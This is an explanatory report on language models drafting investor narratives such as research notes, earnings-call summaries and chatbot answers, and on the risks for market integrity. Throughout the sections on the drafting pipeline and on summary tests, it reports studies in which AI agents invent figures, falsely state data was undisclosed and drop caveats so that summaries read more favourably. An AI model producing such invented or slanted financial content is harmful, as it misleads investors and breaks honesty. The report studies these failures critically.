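# Language models writing investor narratives and the risks for market integrity

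## What investor narratives are and how language models write them

An investor narrative is text that explains a company or market to investors and invites them to buy, hold or sell. Until a few years ago, people wrote nearly all of it. Large language models (LLMs) now draft some of it, from paragraphs in brokers' phone apps to thousand-word research notes. These programs are trained on large amounts of text and write by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Unveils AI Agents to Field Financial Services Tasks* (2026) reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released ten agents for financial work in May 2026. An agent is an LLM that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as search or a spreadsheet. According to Anthropic's *Agents for financial services*, one of the ten reads call transcripts and company filings, updates the analyst's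 financial model and flags changes that affect the case for the stock.

Investor narratives written by language models could harm market integrity, which means that prices reflect honest information and trading is free of fraud and manipulation.

### Three kinds of text

A sell-side analyst works for a brokerage or bank and publishes research and forecasts for investors. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) say the usual report contains an overview of the company and its industry, a recommendation and the argument for it, financial projections, and the risks. Investment banks send most of their reports only to their clients, mainly fund managers.

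Those clients seldom get a separate bill for research. Fund managers have long paid for it through the commissions on their trades. The Congressional Research Service's *The EU’s MIFID II, Broker Research, and the SEC’s No-Action Letters* describes this "soft-dollar" arrangement as combining "trading and research into one price". The industry events behind S&P Global's *Joint Payments and the Future of Research Funding* (2026) suggest that fund managers in Britain and the EU, too, are now working out how to run research that their own clients fund.

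Analysts can have financial reasons to favour a stock. *Analyzing Analyst Recommendations*, a guide the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) last reviewed in 2010, lists several: the analyst's bank may want underwriting work from the company under review, positive reports bring in trades and therefore commissions, and the analyst may own the shares. During the dot-com boom, 12 firms published biased research to please banking clients, as Robert Cook recounts in *Time to Move On*. Cook runs FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, whose rules now separate analysts from bankers. *Do Analyst Conflicts Matter?* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) examined where analysts' employers got their revenue and found more positive recommendations where the potential conflict was larger. Buy ratings still far outnumber Sell ratings. *Where Are Analysts Most Optimistic on Ratings for S&P 500 Companies*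 (Butters, 2026) counted 12,840 ratings in June 2026, of which 59.4% were Buy and 4.9% were Sell. That count can't establish bias, since analysts may simply prefer to cover companies they like, but an LLM that picks up its tone from such reports is learning from a sample skewed towards positive ratings.

LLMs also summarize earnings calls, the quarterly conference calls on which a listed company's managers present results and answer questions. Data vendors sell these summaries to professionals. American Banker's *New AI tools aim to save Wall Street research analysts time* describes early versions from Bloomberg and FactSet that link back to the source documents. Estrada (2025), in *How AI is changing earnings call analysis*, reported that analysts and investors were increasingly using generative AI for these calls. Google Finance added summaries for the public in October 2025, along with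 live calls and transcripts, according to Android Authority's *Boom or bubble?* (2025). Robinhood, a retail broker, offers similar short AI digests that explain why a stock is moving, based on news and analyst reports. They were free to British customers at launch, according to FF News' *Introducing Digests by Robinhood Cortex for Customers in the UK* (2025).

The incentive is harder to identify here. Managers on an earnings call want their quarter to sound good, and the model works from what they say. Vendors compete on brevity and speed, which leaves little room for qualifications. A broker that earns more when customers trade has some reason to prefer an eventful story to a dull one. These incentives are a reason to check for a slant, but they don't prove that one exists. Robinhood states in the small print of its *Cortex Digests* that a digest is "not a research report" and that the company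 does not guarantee its accuracy.

An activist short report is a published attack on a company by someone who profits if its share price falls. The author is usually a fund or a small specialist firm that has sold borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back at a lower price, so the trade pays for the research. The report is free because it works only if other investors read it and sell. Short sellers openly have an incentive to alarm, but they were also early to doubt Enron and Wirecard, which were both frauds, so a financial interest in bad news does not reliably show that the news is false.

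### Why words move prices as well as numbers

According to the SEC's guide, a mention by a popular analyst can briefly move a stock even when nothing about the business has changed. Linying Lv, a finance researcher at Washington University in St. Louis, has provided better evidence by testing whether the prose in analyst reports contains information beyond the reports' forecasts.

*Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?* (Lv, 2025) uses about 1.2 million reports from 2000 to 2023 on companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, mid-sized and small US companies. An LLM converted each report into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the meaning of the text. A ridge regression (a linear model that shrinks its coefficients to avoid fitting noise) then predicted the stock's return over the next 12 months, using only data from earlier months. Lv's strategy was to buy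 the tenth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and short the tenth with the lowest. It earned an average of 1.04% a month between 2005 and 2023, or 0.68% after adjusting for six standard risk factors.

The text still predicted returns after Lv controlled for the analysts' changes in recommendation, earnings forecast and target price. A simple score of positive against negative sentences added almost nothing, so the useful information in the text was more detailed than its overall tone.

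An LLM trained on text from after the reports appeared might already have known what happened next, so Lv reran the test on periods after each model's training data ended. The profits held up. A more important limit for market integrity is that the results don't show that the analysts' writing moved prices. The returns arrived over a year, which suggests that investors were slow to absorb what analysts had written.

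Lv (2024), in *The Value of Information from Sell-side Analysts*, used 122,252 reports on the largest US companies to measure how much of the variation in abnormal returns over the three days around publication each kind of content explained. Revisions to the analysts' numbers explained 9.01%, the text explained 10.19%, and the two together explained 12.28%. The text's lead over the revisions is small and statistically weak. But the text still explained 10.95% with every number removed, which makes it hard to argue that it mattered only because of the figures it contained.

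Analysts often write because something has just happened, so it is hard to separate the effect of their reports from the effect of the event itself. Lv excluded reports published on results days and controlled for earnings surprises. In a stricter test, using reports issued the day after results, the call transcript alone explained 4.20% of the variation and the analyst reports explained 9.72%. This is decent evidence that analysts add something to what managers have said publicly, though it doesn't come from an experiment.

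The two studies also disagree about which passages matter. Over three days, analysis of the income statement accounted for about two thirds of the text's explanatory power. Over a year, the strategic outlook contributed more than any other category, accounting for 41% of the portfolio's return per unit of risk with only 15% of the content. If machine-written text affects readers in the same way, a wrong quarterly figure would cause harm within days, and a slanted account of a company's prospects would cause harm over months. This is a guess, because human analysts wrote Lv's reports.

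Software also reads investor narratives. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to score a company's annual report on 27 fixed questions, then feeds the scores into a formula for ranking stocks. A mistake in the text can affect a trading signal without anyone seeing the mistake.

### Errors, slants and lies

An honest error is a false or misleading statement by someone who believed it and took reasonable care. The error is negligent if the writer or publisher skipped checks that a careful professional would have made. Information-based manipulation is deliberately moving a price by spreading false or misleading statements, rather than by placing deceptive orders or trades. The same sentence, with the same effect on the price, can be any of the three, depending on what the people behind it knew and did. An LLM has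 no position in the stock, so judging generated text means examining whoever set the task, checked the draft or published it.

Framing bias occurs when selection, emphasis or tone changes the impression a text gives, even when each statement is true. It can be innocent or deliberate, and fact-checking each sentence will miss it. The SEC's page about securities analysts links market integrity to clear disclosure of analysts' conflicts of interest, presumably because readers can adjust for a writer's bias if they know about it. There is no equally simple way to disclose a language model's bias.

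Hallucination usually means content that an LLM generates without support. In finance the most troublesome form is the fabricated figure, a number that the source does not contain or support. Researchers count hallucinations in different ways, and the rates they report differ widely. Haque and colleagues count any claim that is missing from the source cited for it, even if the claim is true. They found rates between 11% and 34% for four research agents built on 2025 models. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, count a claim as refuted only if official company documents directly contradict it, and they found rates below 2% for their four agents. Newer models may explain part of the gap, but the stricter test and the easier task probably each explain more. Luo and colleagues gave their agents the right documents, while the agents in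 the other study had to search the web.

### From filing to finished note

Suppose a toolmaker reports second-quarter revenue of $412 million, up 3% from $400 million a year earlier. A business it bought in the spring contributed $20 million of the $412 million, so revenue from the rest of the company fell 2%. The press release leads with the 3% growth, and the finance chief mentions the 2% fall only when an analyst asks on the earnings call.

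Systems differ in detail, but to turn this into a research note, an LLM has to retrieve documents, select and summarize passages, do calculations, write a draft, and pass it to a person.

**Retrieval** gathers the quarterly filing, the press release and the call transcript. If the transcript is missing, the model never sees the 2% fall, and the narrative will omit it unless a reviewer happens to know about it. Narratives can also include material they shouldn't. Luo and colleagues found memos that presented events from after the reporting period as established fact.

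**Selection** comes next. The model has to choose what to include because a filing is many times longer than a note. For the toolmaker, it might take the revenue table and the chief executive's opening remarks and leave out the question-and-answer session. Luo and colleagues give a real example, a memo on the retailer Home Depot by OpenAI's Codex agent. The memo puts quarterly sales growth at 14.1% and lists comparable sales growth, a measure meant to strip out the effect of new and acquired stores, as "not disclosed". The company's earnings release gives it as 0.8%. An investor who sees only the 14.1% gets the impression of a much stronger company. Across 360 memos, Codex wrongly stated 132 times that information was not disclosed.

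**Compression** turns the chosen passages into a sentence or two. "Revenue rose 3% and management expressed confidence" would be accurate for the toolmaker but would lead most readers to believe that the underlying business is growing. This is a clear case of framing bias, which can occur without any intent to mislead.

**Calculation** produces growth rates and margins. Say the toolmaker's first-quarter revenue was $394 million. A model that divides by that figure instead of the year-earlier one gets growth of 4.6% and may label it year-on-year. Both inputs are real and the answer looks reasonable. Models often confuse periods and tables. The Home Depot memo lists three product lines with sales of about $50 billion each in a quarter when the whole company sold $39.7 billion, almost certainly because it used annual figures. *MM-ReportBench* (2026), a test of reports written from tables, found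 that agents mixed up balance sheet and income statement items.

**Drafting** adds an argument and a tone. Luo and colleagues prompted the model for a conclusion that is constructive, mixed or cautious, so it has to take a tone even where the evidence is thin. Its conclusion on Home Depot was "constructive". If its notes show 4.6% growth, the model might well write that the toolmaker is accelerating. Templates can also lead to invented figures. If the house format includes a customer retention rate and the company publishes none, an LLM can make one up, such as 94%. *AlphaEval* (2026), which evaluates agents on work from real businesses, found that they filled analytical gaps with invented numbers. They also contradicted themselves between sections, for example by valuing a market at $50 billion in the summary and $80 billion later, although each paragraph looked plausible on its own.

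**Review** is the last safeguard. Anthropic describes users "reviewing, iterating on, and approving" the work before it reaches a client. Someone checking the toolmaker note can easily confirm the $412 million, which is correct. To catch the error in the 4.6%, they have to redo the calculation. To catch the 94%, they have to search the documents and find that it isn't there. To catch the missing 2%, they have to go back to the call, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

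The more claims a note makes, the more likely it is to contain an error. If each of *n* claims has an independent chance *p* of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. In the study by Luo and colleagues, Claude's memos averaged about 50 claims, of which 1.28% were refuted, so the formula predicts that 47% of memos would contain an error. The actual share was 40.6%, somewhat lower because errors cluster. Across all four agents, it ranged from 37% to 41%. These figures include trivial errors, since the measure doesn't account for importance. The researchers checked 200 of the refuted claims by hand and agreed with 94% of the verdicts. The paper leaves the results of the matching check on claims marked as verified blank, so the number of errors the software missed is unknown.

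### What different kinds of evidence can answer

The fact that a process can go wrong at every step doesn't show that it has harmed a market, and different kinds of evidence address different parts of the question. Surveys and usage records can show how many people write or read with these tools, but reveal little about the quality of the text. Researchers can assess quality by testing models on tasks where the right answer is known in advance, then counting wrong figures or measuring a slant. These tests usually don't involve investors or prices. Studies that match published text to trading data examine whether prices moved when the text appeared, but they have the same persistent problem as Lv's work, which is that news can cause both the writing and the price change. Simulations can explore what happens when a great many machine-written narratives circulate at once, for which there is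 no adequate historical evidence yet, but their results are only as good as their designers' assumptions about behaviour. A documented case establishes that a particular harm occurred, but not how often it occurs. Statutes, court rulings and regulators' own documents are the sources for determining who is legally responsible for the harm.

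## Surveys and usage records of AI in investment research

### Brokers and analysts

A quarter of the brokerage firms that FINRA oversees have told it that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). The figure gives a two-person broker the same weight as a global bank, and many FINRA members publish no research. Some of the increase may come from firms that already used AI but only recently reported it.

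In December 2025 FINRA named "Summarization and Information Extraction" as the most common use of AI, based on a survey of firms and its contacts with other regulators. It found that firms mainly wanted to make internal work more efficient. Much of the text that brokers generate with AI therefore probably goes to a colleague first, and reaches investors only through what that colleague writes or says. In a survey that Risk.net covered in *Everything, everywhere*, research ranked first among the uses of AI in the front offices of banks and brokers, where staff trade and deal with clients.

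The most detailed evidence on analysts' own use of AI comes from Christ, Kim and Yip (2025), who surveyed 190 sell-side analysts at 140 firms and interviewed more than a dozen for *Artificial Intelligence in the equity research industry*. In the survey, 58% used AI at least "a little", and the average answer was 1.77 on a scale from 1 (none at all) to 5 (a great deal). If the other 42% all answered 1, the users averaged about 2.3, which is still below the midpoint of the scale.

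*Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) misquotes this result as showing that 58% of analysts are reluctant to adopt generative AI. Christ and colleagues found that 58% use it, though they also describe the profession as cautious.

The most common use of AI was summarizing text, reported by 56 of the 190 analysts, followed by collecting data, reported by 37. Only 13 used AI to draft client reports or memos, and 6 used it to develop stock recommendations. When asked about benefits, 63 analysts chose a lighter workload or lower costs, and 17 (9%) chose more accurate estimates or forecasts. Most of the others used AI for something else or not at all, so the 9% doesn't show that they tried AI forecasting and found it useless.

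The most common objection was concern about accuracy or bias, which 105 analysts (55%) shared. Some interviewees had seen tools summarize information incorrectly. One analyst had started checking whether an AI system accurately summarized the recommendations in the analyst's own reports, which suggests that some analysts already expect machines to read their reports.

CFOtech Australia reported more positive results from a survey apparently run by a company that sells AI to financial firms. In it, 85% of respondents were at least somewhat confident in AI's factual accuracy when it based its answers on source documents. The two results are compatible because the seller asked about the favourable case, and confidence fell when users couldn't easily check the output.

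### Looking for AI in the reports themselves

Some analysts have reasons not to admit that they use AI, and they may well understate their use in surveys. In June 2024 Corbin Advisors, a consultancy, surveyed 116 institutional investors and sell-side analysts, and about a third said that their firm restricted AI in some way. One analyst told Christ and colleagues that shortly after he visited the ChatGPT website, his boss emailed to ask how he was using it.

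Researchers can instead run analysts' publications through an AI detector, software that estimates the probability that a language model wrote a text. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (Li and Yu, 2026) did this for 32,516 reports from 2023 and 2024 by analysts at 19 brokers and found AI text in 105 of them, about 0.3%.

The detector flagged only 105 reports, few enough that false alarms matter. Li and Yu chose the detector, Pangram, because an independent evaluation found that it stayed accurate even when held to a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. At that rate it would wrongly flag about 160 of 32,516 human-written reports, more than it actually flagged. The true rate is probably much lower. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran Pangram on government documents from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and it flagged almost nothing. Still, 105 reports are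 weak evidence for conclusions about the profession.

Evidence from Italy suggests that detectors pick up actual AI use. Christ and colleagues describe a study by Bertomeu and co-authors, who found that the amount of text flagged as AI-generated in Italian analysts' reports dropped when Italy banned ChatGPT for a month in 2023. If the detector had been responding only to a bland writing style, the ban should have made no difference.

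Although 58% of analysts use AI, a detector finds it in 0.3% of reports, partly because few analysts draft with it and partly because detectors are less reliable on heavily edited text. Using AI to summarize also leaves no trace in the report's text. If an analyst reads a generated summary of an earnings call and then writes a note by hand, a detector should classify the note as human. But if the summary left out the toolmaker's 2% fall in underlying revenue, the note may leave it out too. Detectors can't measure this kind of influence, which may be the most common.

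### What investors ask

Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024), in *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information*, surveyed 2,175 retail investors and found that 47% had used generative AI to process financial information or inform an investment decision. Of those users, 41% used it rarely and 32% used it at least weekly, the latter making up about 15% of the whole sample.

About half the respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. The rest were customers of Public, a brokerage app with its own AI chatbot. Blankespoor and colleagues acknowledge that these people may be more comfortable with technology than most retail investors, so 47% was probably too high for the whole population in 2024. The share may now be above 47%, because nearly half of the non-users said they planned to start.

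The users mostly wanted help with understanding. They used the models to interpret financial data (44%) and define financial terms (41%) more often than to search for information (29%). Those with more financial education used them for harder tasks, such as comparing companies, and more often applied them to call transcripts and analysts' output. Of all respondents, 54% named reliability and accuracy as a limitation.

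Blankespoor and colleagues also classified more than 40,000 questions that investors had asked Public's chatbot. The most common were again requests to explain or interpret, such as "How healthy are their margins?" To answer that, a model has to compare the margins with something, perhaps last year's, a rival's or the company's own target, and the choice can determine whether they look healthy. An investor who asks this is requesting a short investor narrative, which no editor or compliance officer will see before the investor does.

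Records like these avoid the problem of people misremembering or misreporting what they do. The largest set comes from China, where Ecker, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 1.7 million stock-related queries sent to a major AI platform in the first half of 2024. Xitong Li, one of the authors, gives the breakdown in *Interpreting the Stock Market Depends on How Well You Interact*. A query could count towards several categories:

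| What the user wanted | Share of queries |
|---|---|
| Integration, such as explaining causes, judging effects or comparing companies | 77.6% |
| Acquisition, or finding particular information | 44.5% |
| Awareness, such as broad questions about a company or the market | 38.8% |
| Summarization | 3.3% |

Retail investors rarely asked for summaries, the most common use among brokers. Li suggests that they may not know how to ask for a good summary or may not trust one. A simpler explanation is that many of them never meant to read the annual report and want to know what it means for the stock. Business outlook was among the most common topics. Lv's study of analyst reports found that similar material best predicted returns over a year, but there are few figures for checking an answer about business outlook.

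Queries rose around company disclosures and mostly tracked media coverage. Li thinks people hear about an event in the news and then ask the model to explain it. Queries were also more common when managers gave favourable forecasts, but less so when the forecasts were long or covered many topics. This fits the idea that investors turn to AI for context that the company hasn't given them.

The answers also seem to influence what people ask next. When early answers mentioned a measure such as return on equity, users were more likely to bring it up later. Users were also more likely to keep using the platform after concise answers and trading signals that proved correct, and less likely after answers that were long or had many references. This is worrying because it gives a platform a commercial reason to cut the qualifications and sources that careful investors need.

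Ecker and colleagues found that heavier AI use was associated with lower liquidity (the stock was more costly to trade) and stronger signs of informed trading. The tone of the answers also correlated with the stock's abnormal return on the same day. Li says this doesn't show that the answers moved prices. As with analysts' reports, the news itself could explain both the tone and the return.

### Text from companies

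Companies write much of the raw material for investor narratives, and some now use language models to do it. ON Semiconductor and Hewlett Packard Enterprise use AI for first drafts of their quarterly and annual filings, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Slack-Jorgensen (2025) in *AI Is Reshaping Financial Reporting and How Company Leadership is Catching Up*.

The clearest numbers are for corporate press releases, nearly a quarter of which were written by AI in 2024, according to Scimex's *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written by AI*. The Decoder reports that the sample covered 537,413 releases from January 2022 to September 2024, and that the share peaked at 24.3% on the distribution service Newswire. The researchers think the true share is higher because their detector struggles with text that people have heavily edited. Press releases also announce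 products and appointments, so the share for financial results could be quite different.

Estimating the share of AI-written text in a large collection is easier than judging whether a single document is AI-written. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes one method. Researchers measure how often words occur in text that people wrote (*P*) and in comparable text that an LLM wrote (*Q*). They treat the new collection as a mixture, (1 − *α*)*P* + *αQ*, and find the AI share *α* that makes the collection's words most likely. Suppose a word occurs in 1% of human sentences and 5% of AI sentences. If it occurs in 2% of the sentences in a batch of press releases, the estimate of *α* from that word is 25%. The full method combines evidence from many words, so the result doesn't depend on one fashionable expression.

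Fortune (2026) reported that Barron's found one sentence pattern that experts associate with AI, "it's not X, it's Y", in 208 corporate documents in 2025. One example was a shareholder letter from Citizens Financial Group: "Our ship is not just on the horizon—it is coming in". But people wrote sentences like that long before ChatGPT, and models presumably learned the pattern from them. A sharp rise in the pattern may indicate AI use, but it can't establish who wrote any particular letter.

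The evidence on AI use in regulatory filings is mixed. Li and Yu cite Blankespoor, deHaan and Li (2025) for the claim that companies increasingly use LLMs to draft them. In *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure*, Irons ran two commercial detectors on company disclosures and found a significant increase in AI-like text around the release of GPT-4 in early 2023. But Atkinson and O'Bryan mention informal checks from 2026 that found little sign of AI text in SEC filings. Lawyers review filings closely and companies reuse much of the previous year's wording, so AI drafting could be rare there or hard to detect.

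Heavier use of AI could make filings less informative even if every sentence were true. Esade's *When AI writes risk*, a study of risk disclosures in SEC filings, warns that investors who come to expect generic text may stop reading these disclosures carefully. A serious and specific risk might then get less attention than it should.

### Products and sellers' claims

Financial data vendors have built LLMs into the software analysts already use. Xue and colleagues date FactSet's Mercury to December 2023. It answers questions in plain language and produces charts and presentations. S&P's Capital IQ followed with Chat IQ in November 2024, and Bloomberg with Document Insights, which searches millions of company documents, in April 2025. AlphaSense sells a similar service for filings and call transcripts. Its customers include JP Morgan, Amazon and Pfizer, according to Bloomberg Government's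 *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings*. A customer list doesn't show how many employees use the product or what they use it for.

FactSet's managers told investors that clients were making "meaningful usage" of its AI products. The firmest figure supporting this is modest, at just over 50 clients who had joined its preview programme by the end of its 2024 financial year. In a study mainly about changes in the quality of analysts' work, Xue and colleagues found that the share of reports citing FactSet rose from about 25% to nearly 50% after FactSet introduced Mercury. A citation shows that the analyst used FactSet's data, but not necessarily its AI.

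Banks and funds are also building their own tools. Goldman Sachs has an internal assistant that helps find data, build financial models and draft reports, according to a CNBC story that Xue and colleagues cite. Ken Griffin, who runs the hedge fund Citadel, said in May that AI agents were doing work in hours or days that had taken people with master's degrees and PhDs weeks or months. eFinancialCareers' *How is AI changing careers in financial research?* quotes Griffin as a convert who had previously called the technology garbage. His statement is somewhat more credible because he is buying AI rather than selling it, but it is still one executive's impression.

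A few companies go further and sell research as a mass product, including Hudson Labs, Samaya AI and AIBNKO, according to eFinancialCareers. AIBNKO claims to create and distribute "institutional-grade equity research" with no human intervention, and to be able to cover an unlimited number of stocks. Such coverage wouldn't mean that the reports are read or accurate. If such a system made errors at the rate that Luo and colleagues found in their agents' memos, around four in ten reports would go out with at least one wrong claim, without anyone having checked them. At banks, eFinancialCareers argues, a person will still want to check a note before signing it, because the bank is liable for what it publishes.

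There is some precedent for doubting claims like AIBNKO's. Christ and colleagues recount that in 2024 the SEC charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, with making false statements about their use of AI. Companies can also have reasons not to disclose their use of AI, so public statements may overstate or understate it.

These products are changing faster than researchers can survey their users. Ecker and colleagues published in June 2026 on queries from early 2024. Christ and colleagues' reference list dates their survey paper to 2024, and Li and Yu's reports end that year. All of these data predate the finance agents that Anthropic released in May 2026. In the survey by Christ and colleagues, 7% of analysts used AI to draft reports or memos. If that share had doubled every year since 2024, as FINRA's count of firms did over the past year, it would now be above a quarter.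 This estimate extrapolates from a single doubling in a different population and could easily be wrong, but the 7% figure is almost certainly out of date.

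## Tests of framing bias in AI summaries and opinions

Fact-checking misses framing bias, so researchers have to test for it indirectly. Some compare tone scores for the source and the summary. Others look for decision flips, where a reader judges the stock differently after reading the summary than after reading the full document.

### How often a summary changes the verdict

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of decision flips. It aims to measure information fidelity, which is high when a summary leads to nearly the same investment judgment as its source. If a filing would mislead most readers, a faithful summary will mislead them too, because fidelity doesn't require the judgment to be correct.

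The documents were 297 earnings calls and 300 management discussions, the part of a quarterly filing where managers explain the results. They came from companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large US companies, and covered the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. An LLM reduced each document to 20 bullet points, 4% to 5% of the original length.

The readers were also LLMs, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which Lee and colleagues call decision models. Each read the source or the summary and gave three probabilities for the stock's return over the next quarter: bearish (a loss of more than 5%), bullish (a gain of more than 5%) and neutral (anything in between). The researchers told the models to use only the document and ignore the share price and anything else they knew about the company. They then averaged three runs and took the most probable label as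 the verdict.

The flip rate is the share of documents for which the summary and the source produce different verdicts. A second measure, total variation distance, captures how far the probabilities moved, whether or not the verdict changed:

*d* = ½ Σ |*p*<sub>summary</sub>(*v*) − *p*<sub>source</sub>(*v*)|

The sum runs over the three labels *v*. A distance of 0 means the probabilities are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap.

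Suppose a decision model reads a filing and assigns probabilities of 0.2 to bearish, 0.3 to neutral and 0.5 to bullish. After reading the summary, it assigns 0.45, 0.3 and 0.25. The bearish and bullish probabilities have each changed by 0.25, so the distance, which is half the total change, is 0.25. The verdict has flipped from bullish to bearish. But a move from 0.28, 0.35 and 0.37 to 0.28, 0.37 and 0.35 also flips the verdict, from bullish to neutral, at a distance of only 0.02. The flip rate on its own can therefore make trivial changes look serious.

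LLMs don't always give the same answer twice, so Lee and colleagues also had the decision models reread the unchanged source. The summaries in this comparison are by GPT-5.4 mini, working in a single pass:

| | Management discussions | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that flipped on rereading the source | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Verdicts that flipped after a one-pass summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Average distance on rereading | 0.050 | 0.041 |
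| Average distance after a one-pass summary | 0.153 | 0.128 |

The distance roughly tripled, so borderline cases can't be the whole explanation. Three other summarizing models also produced more than twice as many flips as rereading did. Allowing 40 bullets instead of 20 brought the probabilities closer to those from the source, but the flip rate stayed well above the rereading rate. Two programs that shorten a text by deleting low-information words had flip rates between 41% and 60%, worse than the LLMs that rewrote it.

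These are cheap, small models, of the kind a vendor might well choose for summarizing thousands of documents. Larger models may do better.

### Missing context

For example, managers on a Lockheed Martin earnings call described the opportunity from Golden Dome, a planned US missile defence system, as fluid and not yet possible to quantify. They also warned that they couldn't rule out further problems in older programmes on which the company had already taken charges. GPT-5.4 mini's summary called munitions and Golden Dome "the main new upside" and omitted the warning. Gemini gave a neutral verdict after reading the call and a bullish one after reading the summary.

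To find out how common this is, Lee and colleagues split the management discussions into single facts and had an LLM label each one. A headline fact carries the main investment signal. A context fact is a caveat, comparison or offsetting item that changes how readers should interpret the headline fact. The rest is boilerplate. For the toolmaker, the 3% revenue growth is a headline fact, and the 2% fall excluding the acquisition is context. Context made up 25% of the facts in the management discussions but only 9% of those in the one-pass summaries. Earnings calls are shorter, and their summaries kept most of the context.

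The researchers then added the missing context facts back to the summaries that had flipped a verdict. For management discussions, this restored the source's verdict in 37% of flips. Adding the same number of boilerplate or random facts restored it in 16% to 19%, so the context itself seems to account for roughly 20 percentage points. For earnings calls, adding context restored the verdict in 33% of flips, compared with 19% to 27% for boilerplate or random facts.

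That makes missing context an important cause of flips, but probably not the main one. The labels are also somewhat biased towards this explanation. The labelling model was told to call a fact context if removing it would change how the decision model read a headline, so the category is partly defined by the effect the experiment was designed to detect. Labels from human analysts would make a stronger test.

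New instructions telling the summarizing model to keep the context lowered the flip rate for management discussions from 31.5% to 21.2%. For earnings calls, the rate fell from 24.9% to 22.1%, which is within the margin of error. The instructions also told the model that a decision model would judge the summary and asked it to preserve the source's verdict. Some of the improvement may therefore come from tailoring summaries to the test, and the instructions might do less to preserve an analyst's verdict.

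Lee and colleagues propose adding an audit. Two models each write a summary with context, then an agent looks up the passages on which they disagree and picks the summary that the source supports better. The agent can't edit either summary, because its edits reduced fidelity in early trials. The audit lowered the share of verdicts that flipped to 19.5% for management discussions and 19.9% for calls, still about three times the rate from rereading. Its advantage over only asking for context was not statistically significant.

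A lower flip rate is useful only if the source's verdict was worth preserving. Lee and colleagues tested this by using both kinds of summary in a commercial product that forecasts stock returns. They measured the correlation between the product's stock rankings and actual returns in the next quarter. The correlation with audited summaries was 8.3% higher than with the original documents and 23.8% higher than with one-pass summaries. These figures imply that the correlation was about 12.5% lower with one-pass summaries than with the originals, which suggests that the lost material mattered for prices. But the evidence comes from one product, and the paper gives only relative changes, so the underlying correlations could be small.

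### Do summaries lean positive?

Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, describe a "narrative bias" in which a model gives a coherent explanation that the evidence doesn't justify. Their example is an earnings-call summary that presents a clean growth story and leaves out scattered warning signs. They trace the bias to training, which rewards fluent and consistent text more than faithful accounts of conflicting signals. They reviewed 164 papers on LLMs in finance and found that each of the five biases on their list was discussed in at most 28% of the papers.

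Kong and colleagues also argue that summaries tend to make neutral or negative text more positive. They cite Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), who found in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* that LLM output changed the tone of the source in 26.42% of cases.

An earlier version of the study, by Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, breaks down the changes by direction. It used 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, and classified each text as positive, neutral or negative. Adding up the shifts in each direction gives a mixed picture:

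| Summarizing model | News: more positive | News: more negative | Reviews: more positive | Reviews: more negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.2% | 10.6% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.0% | 10.1% | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| Phi-3 mini | 16.4% | 9.8% | 10.7% | 23.8% |

The news summaries drifted slightly positive, mostly because negative interviews became neutral. The review summaries showed no such drift, and Phi-3 mini's shifted strongly negative, so Kong and colleagues' interpretation fits only half of this data. An LLM classified the tone, and a mistake on either the original or the summary could count as a change in tone. The models were small and are now old, and none of the material was financial.

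The study's summaries also tended to resemble the beginning of the source more than the middle or end. If summaries of earnings calls do the same, they would favour the company, because awkward facts like the toolmaker's 2% fall often emerge only in the questions at the end.

Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023) reported a different pattern in *Bloated Disclosures*, where summaries amplified the source's existing tone. Their results are provisional at best. A 2024 draft carries a notice that the authors were re-evaluating their "data, methods, and conclusions", and Nikolaev withdrew the paper from its preprint server in October 2025. The paper is still useful because it suggests how tests of tone can appear to contradict each other.

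Kim and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo summarize 1,790 management discussions from annual reports and 8,537 earnings calls, dated 2009 to 2020. They scored tone by counting positive and negative words from a financial dictionary and calculating (positive − negative) / (positive + negative). In the more positive half of the calls, the average score rose from 0.398 in the source to 0.424 in the summary. In the less positive half, it fell from 0.092 to 0.082. Summaries of the management discussions were also more extreme in tone than their sources.

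This could happen if a summary drops routine phrases that contain equal numbers of positive and negative words. Suppose a call contains 60 positive and 40 negative words, which gives a score of 0.2. If the summary drops 30 of each, 30 positive and 10 negative words remain, and the score rises to 0.5. In the same way, a call with 40 positive and 60 negative words would go from −0.2 to −0.5.

Amplification can also look like a positive drift if the sources are mostly positive. Kim and colleagues' figures imply that the mean score rose from 0.245 to 0.253 across all the earnings calls, which are positive on average. Management discussions are negative on average, and their mean score fell from −0.360 to −0.366. The model and task were the same for both kinds of document. A researcher who tested only earnings calls might have concluded that summaries lean positive.

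The shift towards neutral in product reviews is compatible even with the amplification result, though the two look like opposites. A gushing review can become a flat summary with three positive words and no negative ones. A classifier might well label that summary neutral, while Kim and colleagues' formula would give it the highest possible score, because the formula ignores how many emotional words a text contains.

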